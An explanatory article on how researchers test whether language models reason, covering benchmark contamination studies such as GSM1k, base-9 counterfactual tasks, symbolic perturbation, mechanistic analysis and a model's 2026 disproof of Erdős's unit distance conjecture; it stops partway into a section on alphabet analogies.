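# How researchers test whether AI models really reason, and whether the tests agree

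## What the question is and how four methods define it

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can solve mathematics problems, write software and pass professional examinations. Researchers disagree about whether the models do these things by reasoning, which ordinarily means reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow from one another. The rival explanation is that the models reproduce patterns from the text on which their developers trained them, so a correct answer may depend more on that text than on working through the problem. Because either explanation could account for many correct answers, researchers have built special tests to tell them apart. These tests check for different things, which is part of why the people who run them disagree.

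In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but researchers still dispute how such models do it. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that the model reasons as a person would, while Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects it does something closer to retrieval from its training text. Both accept that the models get real results. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, says the method also matters because people want the right answer for the right reason, so that they can trust the system.

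### Language models and chains of thought

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes information through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, numbers or punctuation marks. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 1,000, so "27 + 15 =" is four tokens. From those four, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and ideally "42" gets the highest. To produce a longer answer, the program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for each new token.

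The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. During pre-training, the model processes training data consisting of billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce its mistakes. During post-training, developers refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Mathematics and programming suit this method well because a computer can check the answers. Many developers disclose little about their training data, so outsiders usually cannot look up whether it included a particular question.

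A chain of thought is the text a model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference it can make with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube" and then justified that answer for each line. A model that wrote a chain of thought went through the riddle line by line, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

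Chains of thought began in 2022 as a prompting technique. According to Quanta Magazine, users found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the request included examples of written-out reasoning, or just asked the model to think step by step. Developers then began training language models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. These are called reasoning models, and the first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. The name describes the training and the output, but doesn't settle whether the models reason. Drew McDermott warned computer scientists about this kind of naming in 1976, when he complained that colleagues labelled part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumed what they had to demonstrate.

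### GSM8K, a benchmark of school problems

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring them. The most important benchmark for the experiments on reasoning is GSM8K, because several of them use its problems. "GSM" stands for "Grade School Math", and "8K" for the roughly 8,000 problems it contains. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), with about 7,500 problems for training and about 1,000 for testing.

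People wrote the problems. Each takes two to eight steps and needs little beyond addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of cookies, two dozen to a batch, and sixteen people share them equally. The solver has to work out that this makes eight dozen, convert that to 96, and divide by sixteen to get six each. Most of the difficulty lies in reading the situation correctly and putting the steps in order, which is why the problems came to be used as a test of reasoning.

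Cobbe and colleagues also tried to make each problem fairly distinct from the rest, so that success on the test portion would be meaningful. In earlier collections, many problems shared one template and differed only in surface details, so a model could do well by learning the template.

Two weaknesses remained. The usual scoring checks only the final number, which a solver can reach by a wrong route. The second weakness grew as GSM8K became popular. The benchmark is public, and developers gather training data from the internet, so its questions may well have ended up in that data. When a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them, the problem is called contamination, and the benchmark then tests memory instead of reasoning.

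In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier exposure to similar problems can matter even if a model has not seen the exact question. A model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K may have to work out the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Both correct answers receive the same score, so they conclude that accuracy alone is weak evidence about the process behind an answer. Researchers therefore have to decide what other evidence to use.

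### Defining a property by its test

An operational definition defines a property by how to test for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes the work of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who originated the idea. Bridgman produced pressures in the laboratory so high that every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new measures, which raised a practical worry about what "pressure" meant where no instrument could register it.

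Bridgman's main example, in a 1927 book, was length. A carpenter measures the length of a table by laying a ruler along it. An astronomer cannot measure the distance to the Moon that way, and instead times a beam of light going there and back. People speak of "length" in both cases. Bridgman held that two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, which should have two names. In practice, he allowed scientists to keep one name as long as both procedures give the same figures, within experimental error, wherever both apply.

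Philosophers now mostly reject the strong version of this doctrine, which holds that a concept means nothing beyond the operations used to measure it. The modest version is still useful for a word as loose as "reasoning". Anyone who says that a model does or does not reason has applied some test, and that test shows what they meant by the word. By Bridgman's concession, we can use one word for what several tests measure if they agree about the same models, but if they disagree, the word may cover several properties.

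### Four tests and one small sum

Mia has 27 stickers and buys 15 more. How many does she have now? The answer is 42. This problem is simpler than any in GSM8K, and researchers would use it differently under each of four methods.

Contamination studies test models on new questions. They implicitly define reasoning as success on questions the model cannot have seen. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) contrast "true reasoning ability" with the effects of leaked test data. To tell the two apart, they commissioned human writers to compose new problems in the style of GSM8K. The sticker problem would count, even if it were otherwise ordinary, as long as someone had just written it and kept it off the internet.

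A counterfactual task keeps a familiar task but changes one of its rules, so that the habitual answer is wrong. Here a model reasons if it still succeeds under the changed rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, put the idea in a compact form. They treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output under a set of background conditions w, which they call a world. Ordinary testing varies x. A counterfactual test varies w:

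- f = addition, x = (27, 15), w = base 10: the output is 42.
- f = addition, x = (27, 15), w = base 9: the output is 43.

Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. In the next column, 2, 1 and the carried 1 make 4. This is the procedure children learn at school, with one number changed. If the two versions are equally hard, a model that has the procedure in a general form should do about as well in either base, while a model with habits that fit only base 10 should do worse in base 9.

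Wu and colleagues require a test to depart from a task's usual conditions and to check that the model has understood the change. The changed rule need not be new to the model; base 9, for example, appears in textbooks. To check that a model understands base 9, they ask which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18. Without this check, a model that missed the instruction would look the same as one that could not carry it out.

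Symbolic perturbation keeps a problem's rules but changes its details. The researcher turns a test question into a template and fills it with new names and numbers. Mia's 27 and 15 might become 64 and 18, which makes the answer 82. On this approach, a model reasons if its success is stable under changes that should not affect the solution method. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applies this to GSM8K problems and explicitly defines logical reasoning as a process in which an agent uses logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. The novelty requirement is meant to rule out a solver that merely imitates steps it has seen before.

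Mirzadeh and colleagues added a harder variant, in which the question includes a remark that sounds relevant but is not. In their best-known example, someone picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average, which does not affect the count. Similarly, Mia's question could mention that four of the stickers are small, and the answer would still be 42. Invariance means giving the same correct answer to versions of a question that differ only in ways that should not matter.

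These three methods all judge a model by what it writes. Mechanistic analysis studies the internal computation that produces the answer, usually by altering parts of it and observing the effect. On this view, a model reasons if it gets its answer by the right kind of internal computation. Nikankin and colleagues ask whether models add by using a robust, reusable algorithm, like a child who has learned column addition, or by recalling sums memorised from the training data. To apply their method to the sticker problem, a researcher would first reduce it to "27 + 15 =". While the model processes that line, the researcher replaces the output of one internal component with the output the same component gave for "64 + 18 =". If the probability of "42" falls and that of "82" rises, the component helps produce the sum. After many such replacements, the researcher can tell which components matter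 and start to work out what each one does.

| Method | Version of the sticker problem | Correct answer | Implicit definition: a model reasons if... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination study | 27 stickers and 15 more, in a question that is new and unpublished | 42 | it succeeds on questions it cannot have seen |
| Counterfactual task | 27 and 15 more, with all numbers in base 9 | 43 | it succeeds when a rule changes |
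| Symbolic perturbation | 64 and 18 more | 82 | its success is stable under irrelevant changes |
| Symbolic perturbation with an irrelevant remark | 27 and 15 more; four of the stickers are small | 42 | (the same definition, in a harder test) |
| Mechanistic analysis | "27 + 15 =", while researchers alter parts of the network: which internal steps produce the sum? | 42 | the right kind of internal computation produces its answers |

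The definitions can give different verdicts even on a problem this small, as two imaginary programs show. The first takes the first two numbers in any problem and looks up their sum in a stored table of 10,000 entries, one for each pair from 0 to 99. It gets both the new question and 64 and 18 right, and the remark about small stickers doesn't change its answer because it never reads that far. In base 9 it still answers 42, which is wrong, and anyone who inspected its workings would find no addition.

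The other program adds correctly in columns, in whatever base the question specifies, but it subtracts any quantity that appears next to the word "small". It passes the test in base 9, and an analyst who watched it work on "27 + 15 =" would find a textbook algorithm. But when the question says that four of Mia's stickers are small, the program answers 38 instead of 42.

So the table-reader passes the symbolic perturbation test and fails the counterfactual and mechanistic tests, while the column-adder does the reverse. Bridgman's condition for keeping a single name does not hold for these two. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether it holds for language models, because developers wrote neither a table nor an algorithm into them and cannot look up which one, if either, the training produced.

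## Questions the model cannot have seen: GSM1k, Qwen2.5 and open mathematical problems

Researchers have used three increasingly strict methods to keep test questions out of a model's training data. They have written new questions to match an old benchmark, generated arithmetic problems at random, and given models problems that nobody had solved.

### A fresh twin of GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI called their new problems GSM1k. They wanted the new test to differ from GSM8K only in whether the questions had been public. If a model scored lower on GSM1k, the difference would estimate how much earlier exposure had raised its GSM8K score.

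The writers looked at three GSM8K problems and then, without using language models, composed new ones that took a specified number of steps. In one GSM8K problem, James sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year (624). In a GSM1k problem, Lee buys six shares at $40 each, and the solver must find the price per share that would give a $24 profit ($44). Reviewers checked every problem, and other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. Zhang and colleagues dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models do worse with large numbers, which left 1,205 problems.

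A lower score on GSM1k would mean little if its problems were harder than GSM8K's. In one test of this, 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a set of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the GSM1k problems may have been slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both.

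In the final version of the paper, the largest drop in accuracy is 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models lost accuracy at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored about the same on both tests. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are little help in judging current products, but they show how large the effect of exposure was.

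Accuracy dropped less on GSM1k than many people had feared. Even the models with the largest drops could solve problems that were certainly new to them. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many problems as a Llama model 25 times its size.

The leading models may have lost so little because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models had become good enough at such problems that having seen some of them no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and they doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. This evidence is circumstantial, because they could not inspect the training data.

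They also tested whether memorised questions caused the drops. Researchers can run a language model over an existing text and see what probability it gave each token. Zhang and colleagues did this with GSM8K's test questions. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities and divided by the number of characters, which let them compare models that split text into tokens differently. Models that predicted the questions more strongly tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. (Elsewhere the paper gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation itself 0.6.)

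Either figure leaves many exceptions. The models that predicted GSM8K most and least strongly were two versions of the same Mistral model, and their scores dropped by similar amounts. The Llemma models predicted the text strongly, but their scores barely dropped. Their developers had published the training data and found a few GSM8K questions in it, so a small amount of contamination did no measurable harm in this case. The Math-Shepherd model had one of the largest drops, although it predicted the questions rather weakly. Its developers had trained it with rewards for individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rewards revealed GSM8K's solutions to the model without showing it the questions.

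The gap between the two tests therefore measures more than copying. A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark by collecting similar problems to train on, or by training several versions and releasing the one that scores best on it.

### Unfinished questions and random rewards

GSM1k lets researchers infer memorization from a lower score. They can also test for it directly by giving a model the beginning of a test question and seeing whether it can supply the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They are a different team from those behind the base-9 test and GSM1k.

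They wanted to explain why Qwen2.5 improved on standard benchmarks even when other researchers trained it with random rewards. Reinforcement learning on mathematics normally gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Llama models trained with random rewards gained little or nothing. Qwen2.5 may have been so good at mathematics that almost any training brought its ability out, or it may have already seen the answers.

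One question in MATH-500, a set of 500 problems harder than those in GSM8K, asks, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is 2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" Wu and colleagues gave the models only the words before 2²⁴. Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question, about divisors, and answered that.

The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a question word for word after seeing the first 60% of it. AIME is an annual American mathematics competition for school students.

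| Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5, its score was only 2%. The contrast between two years of the same competition is especially informative because the style of the questions hardly changes from year to year, so general skill at guessing how they continue would have helped with both.

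Wu and colleagues also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. The training algorithm limits how far a token's probability should move in one update, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. If random rewards push the probability beyond a limit, the algorithm tends to push it back. But a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because no probability exceeds 1. The algorithm can therefore correct a large fall in that token's probability but never a rise, so on average the probability drifts upwards. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such bias. Random rewards therefore strengthen the tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, which for a memorised question include the answer.

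To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from random numbers and operations. The problems did not exist until the program ran, so nobody had published them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when trained on them with accurate rewards, and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

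This supports the contamination explanation, but the comparison is less direct than the one between GSM8K and GSM1k. The new problems are bare calculations, while MATH-500 has questions in words. The team also had to change the reward to give partial credit for close answers, because answers often ran to many decimal places. In addition, the standard chat format had lowered the model's starting score on MATH-500, so some of the original improvement came from recovering accuracy that the model already showed without that format.

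The same experiments also gave evidence that Qwen2.5 had mathematical ability. When trained with accurate rewards on the new arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded its earlier best attempts, and Llama did not. So Qwen2.5 had memorised much of a benchmark, which Llama had not, and was also better at mathematics than Llama.

### Having a memory and needing it

A model that can recite a question has probably seen it, but it may not use that memory when it is given the whole question and allowed to write out a solution. In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) separate having seen a question from using the memory of it by making the model answer immediately, without writing a chain of thought.

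When a model's weights are public, Lan and colleagues write the start of its final answer, so the model can only fill in the result. A few models can do some calculations without written steps, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model remembers the question. They therefore write a comparison question for each original, with new wording and new numbers, much as in symbolic perturbation. In one original, Jack's six books make a stack 12 inches thick, at 80 pages to the inch, and the model must find the average number of pages per book, which is 160. In the new version, Emily has five notebooks in a 15-inch stack, at 90 pages to the inch, and the answer is 270. A model that does much better on Jack's question than on Emily's has probably stored something about the original.

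They tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-Math whose developers had confirmed that GSM8K's training problems were in its data. The percentages below are the shares of questions the model answered correctly.

| How the model answered | Original questions | Reworded, same numbers | New wording and new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 45.8% | 42.0% | 33.4% |
| After a chain of thought | 95.8% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

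Without a chain of thought, the model did about 12 percentage points better on questions it had seen. It kept most of this advantage when the questions were reworded, so it had stored more than their exact wording. Changing the numbers made no significant difference on GSM1k, which the model had not seen.

Lan and colleagues conclude that written reasoning hides memorisation. But the second row also supports a more favourable reading, because the model solved new versions of the problems as often as the old ones when it could write out its steps. Although it had memorised some answers, this contamination explained almost none of its high score on these problems.

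The researchers also tested commercial models. They summarise the evidence for contamination in a score that runs from 0.5, meaning no evidence, to 1. They start from the p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no contamination, and calculate

- B = 1 / (−e · p · ln p)
- score = B / (B + 1)

For p = 0.01, B is about 8 and the score is 0.89. If p is above about 0.37, Lan and colleagues set B to 1. B is the strongest evidence for contamination that such a p-value could provide, so the score is best read as an upper limit. Based on accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.86 for GSM8K and 0.98 for MATH-500. The later GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 for both, and Lan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had cleaned its training data. However, they could only instruct the GPT models to answer without reasoning, and they acknowledge that such instructions may work less well as developers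 train models to reason step by step.

All these studies examine models whose training data outsiders know only in part. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed that uncertainty by training their own models. They inserted questions from several benchmarks into 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, choosing at random whether each question appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also trained matching models without the insertions.

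On the smaller collection of text, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks, which cover factual knowledge and everyday common sense. But seeing some of a benchmark's questions brought little or no improvement on its other questions. In WinoGrande, each question has a near-identical partner in which a small change reverses the correct answer. After the model had seen one of the pair, it did worse on the partner than on entirely unfamiliar questions, because it repeated the answer it had learned. Accuracy also fell as the number of copies rose if a question appeared in training as multiple choice and the researchers tested it as fill-in-the-blank.

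These results support the idea behind GSM1k, that memorising questions differs from learning to solve them and that researchers can use new questions to distinguish the two. They also show that the effect of exposure varies. The models trained on five times as much text memorised the same insertions less well. When Wei and colleagues inserted questions only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Commercial developers train on far more text than these experiments used, so one copy of a question may have no lasting effect, although larger models need fewer copies to memorise a question. None of the inserted benchmarks requires long solutions like those in MATH-500.

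### A problem nobody had solved

Even a newly written school problem resembles thousands of older ones. An open research problem is a stricter test because no one can have published a correct answer to it. The best-documented case is the one OpenAI announced in May 2026.

If n points are placed on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? With neighbouring points one unit apart, nine points in a row give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that a finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are five steps apart along a row or column, or three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges then has 12 partners at distance one, compared with 4 in the simple grid. With a spacing of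 one sixty-fifth, it has 36.

Erdős chose the spacing carefully and obtained about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed for nearly 80 years.

The model proved them wrong. It showed that there is a fixed number δ greater than zero such that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Although this value is small, it does not shrink as n grows, so with enough points the new arrangements have more pairs than any version of Erdős's grid.

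OpenAI (2026) says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. The model was not built for mathematics or connected to software that searches through proof strategies. The proof is correct. A group of outside mathematicians checked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. That version assumes only two results, both from earlier work.

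Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, explain how the proof works and where its parts came from. Each point in Erdős's grid corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, which need more coordinates to describe each number, and let the number of coordinates increase without limit. In any single system, the count of useful unit-length steps grows slowly, as it does in Erdős's grid, but along a suitable infinite sequence of systems it grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The proof then projects the resulting high-dimensional grid onto the plane in a way that keeps the unit distances.

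Alon and colleagues describe the move to ever larger systems as a new ingredient. Much of the rest was already in the literature. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had developed the theory showing that suitable sequences exist, and other mathematicians had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument similar to the one that produces the unit-length numbers, though for a different purpose and with many differences in detail.

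Mathematicians put different weight on the new and old parts. Arul Shankar, one of the nine who wrote the *Remarks*, says the paper shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one; they had mostly been trying to prove Erdős right.

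Wood also objects that the model did not credit very similar ideas in the literature, which would be professional malpractice in a person who knew of them. The model very probably encountered some of those ideas in training, but OpenAI has not published the training data, and a missing citation does not show whether the model drew on a particular paper or arrived at the idea independently. Outsiders cannot settle this from the chain of thought either, because OpenAI released only an edited version.

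At one stage of the proof, the model does extra work to control the behaviour of a limited set of prime numbers in its number systems. Alon and colleagues point out that a stronger published result, with infinitely many suitable primes, would have made this work unnecessary. If the model had simply been looking up the best available tool, it should have found that result. This suggests that it built this part of the proof from more basic materials, although it could also have followed a weaker source that nobody has identified.

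### Retrieving an answer and retrieving a method

The unit distance proof gave a new answer, so it meets the definition of reasoning as success on questions the model cannot have seen. That definition has a gap, however, because a new answer does not require a new method. A pocket calculator uses a fixed procedure to produce sums that no one has ever written down. But using familiar methods cannot disqualify a model, because mathematicians use them all the time.

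Kambhampati describes what language models do as approximate retrieval rather than reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) explains that a database returns an exact record, while a language model reconstructs a likely continuation word by word. The result can therefore differ from everything in the training data and still depend on close resemblance to it. In later comments to Quanta Magazine, he places this process between pattern matching and reasoning, but nearer to pattern matching. On his account, a model trained on mathematics and code has seen many examples of what solution steps look like. It imitates such steps and combines them into a plausible result, which someone can then verify. The chain of thought helps by making useful continuations more likely, somewhat as a person might mumble to jog their memory.

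*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence about what models take from their training data. The team studied which documents had most influenced particular answers from two models made by the company Cohere, one five times the size of the other. In principle, a researcher could delete a document, retrain the model and see how the probability of its answer changed. Doing that for millions of documents is impossible, so the team used a mathematical approximation of the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training.

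For each model, the researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. One factual question asked for the height of the world's tallest mountain. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

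For the questions about slopes, the influential documents often explained the method, and many contained the formula (the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance) or code that applies it. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers. The factual questions mostly did not share influential documents in this way. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were combining knowledge of procedures, which they regard as different from retrieval.

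The researchers sampled only a small part of the training data, and they acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents with worked answers that the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums. When they searched part of the sample, they found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that had little influence on the models' answers. They call their results evidence, not proof, and accept that a model may retrieve answers it has seen often enough. They also chose kinds of question that the models already answered with at least 80% accuracy, so the study provides little evidence about harder problems or about what happens when a model fails.

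Kambhampati could accept nearly all of this, because a model that retrieves a procedure and fills in new numbers is still retrieving. That description seems fair for calculating a slope, where the procedure is a single formula, but it is harder to apply to the unit distance proof. No document contained the whole procedure, most experts believed the opposite of the conclusion, and one bad step among many would have invalidated the argument. The model also had no proof checker, such as Lean, to correct it along the way. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine, when asked about this, that humans don't use Lean when they reason either.

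If approximate retrieval includes choosing methods from distant fields, adapting them and joining them so that every step follows from the last, then it covers the proof. It also covers most of what mathematicians mean by reasoning, so the disagreement is largely about a word. The narrower version, in which success depends on resemblance to familiar examples, can be tested. In 2024 Kambhampati proposed making retrieval less effective and seeing whether the model still succeeds. An open problem does this only partly, because its answer is missing from the training data but the methods are still there in their usual form. A single success also doesn't show how often the model fails, and an open problem has no comparable set of problems, as GSM8K has in GSM1k, against which to measure a drop. To find out how far a model depends on the familiar form of a method, researchers have to change the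 method's rules.

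## Familiar tasks with changed rules: base-9 addition and altered alphabets

The base-9 test comes from a 2023 study in which Wu and colleagues applied the counterfactual method to eleven tasks, comparing the default version of each with at least one altered version. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM-2. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, but researchers still use the design and still disagree about what a lower score under a changed rule means.

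### Eleven tasks and their altered versions

The models had to add pairs of two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 10, 11 or 16, with 1,000 pairs for each base. To add 27 and 62 in base 9, a solver starts with the right-hand column, where 7 and 2 make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 also make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1 again, which gives 100. In base 10, the two numbers are 25 (2 × 9 + 7) and 56 (6 × 9 + 2), and their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9. A model that adds as it would in base 10 will answer 89, although base 9 has no digit 9.

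Wu and colleagues also invented ThonPy, a programming language identical to Python except that positions in a sequence start from 1 instead of 0. The expression "qrstu"[4] picks out the letter u in Python and t in ThonPy. They asked the models to work out what ThonPy programs would output, and also to write some. For chess, they swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. In the card game SET, a player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features: colour, shape, shading and number. In the altered game, exactly two of the three cards had to match in number. The remaining tasks covered logic, word order, compass directions, drawing, guitar and ukulele chords, and melodies.

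Each task had its own comprehension check. In chess, for example, the model had to state where the knights and bishops now start. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when it was prompted to think step by step, with its score on the check in the last column.

| Task | Changed rule | Default version | Changed version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
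| Working out a program's output | positions start from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Completing a SET | two numbers match, one differs | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Judging chess openings | knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Naming a note in a melody | a key other than the usual one | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

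GPT-4 passed most of the checks, so misunderstanding the instructions explains little of the drop. Most of its scores under the changed rules were also well above chance. A random answer to a sum is almost never right, so a model that gets 38.6% of sums right must have some ability to add in base 9. Chess is an exception, because half of the openings were legal and guessing would have scored 50%.

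Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill at these tasks but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. They say that one model can both reason and recite, the two possibilities named in their title. As evidence, they note that models that did better on a default task usually did better on its altered version too, as one would expect if some of the skill carried over.

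Results on longer sums also suggested that familiarity helps. GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell only from 98.2% on two-digit numbers to 83.4% on four-digit numbers, while in base 16 it fell from 74.0% to 9.1%. Wu and colleagues take the slow decline in base 10 as a sign of memorised answers. However, there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen most of them. Familiarity probably helped in other ways too, for instance by making each step of the addition more reliable.

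### Too little practice, or no general procedure?

People also make more mistakes under unfamiliar rules. An adult who easily adds 27 and 62 in base 10 has to slow down in base 9 and may forget to carry at nine, but still understands addition. Similarly, a model with a general procedure might score lower under changed rules because it has had less practice with them or because the task is harder.

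Wu and colleagues accept that they could not always make the two versions of a task equally hard. Sums have more digits on average in base 9 than in base 10, and base 11 has an extra digit symbol. A melody in an unusual key may take two steps, recalling the note in the familiar key and then shifting it. They suggest that a model that does this may be too closely fitted to the familiar key. But they describe the method as natural and common among musicians, so using it is weak evidence against a model.

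Wu and colleagues' main reply uses a distinction made famous by the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence, which is what a system is able to do, and performance, which is what it does under given conditions. They suppose that people have the competence to follow changed rules and would show it if they had enough time, but they did not test any people.

Their data do help to separate difficulty from practice, because the amount of exposure explains differences in accuracy that difficulty doesn't. Base 8 is about as hard as base 9, but when GPT-4 answered immediately, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and only 23.4% in base 9. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so the internet contains far more examples of them. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with one that many guitarists use. PaLM-2 scored higher with north and south swapped (95%) than with the usual directions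 (84%), perhaps because some graphics software measures height downwards.

When Wu and colleagues put up to 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. The model could not have copied most of its base-9 answers from the examples, because there are 5,184 possible pairs of two-digit numbers in that base. Its weights were also unchanged, so it must have been applying a procedure it had at least partly learned already. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap of about 11 points remained between base 9 and base 10, and that further examples were bringing diminishing gains. Still, GPT-4's first score badly understated what it could do, and much of the original gap came from the model failing to use an ability it had.

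### The alphabet in a new order

The number-base experiment did not compare models with people, but a dispute about analogies led to research that did. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of analogy problems about as well as people, without seeing any solved examples. In one kind, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way, to i j k m. In a harder kind, p q r changes to p q s, and the solver has to make the matching change to cold, cool, warm, which gives cold, cool, hot.

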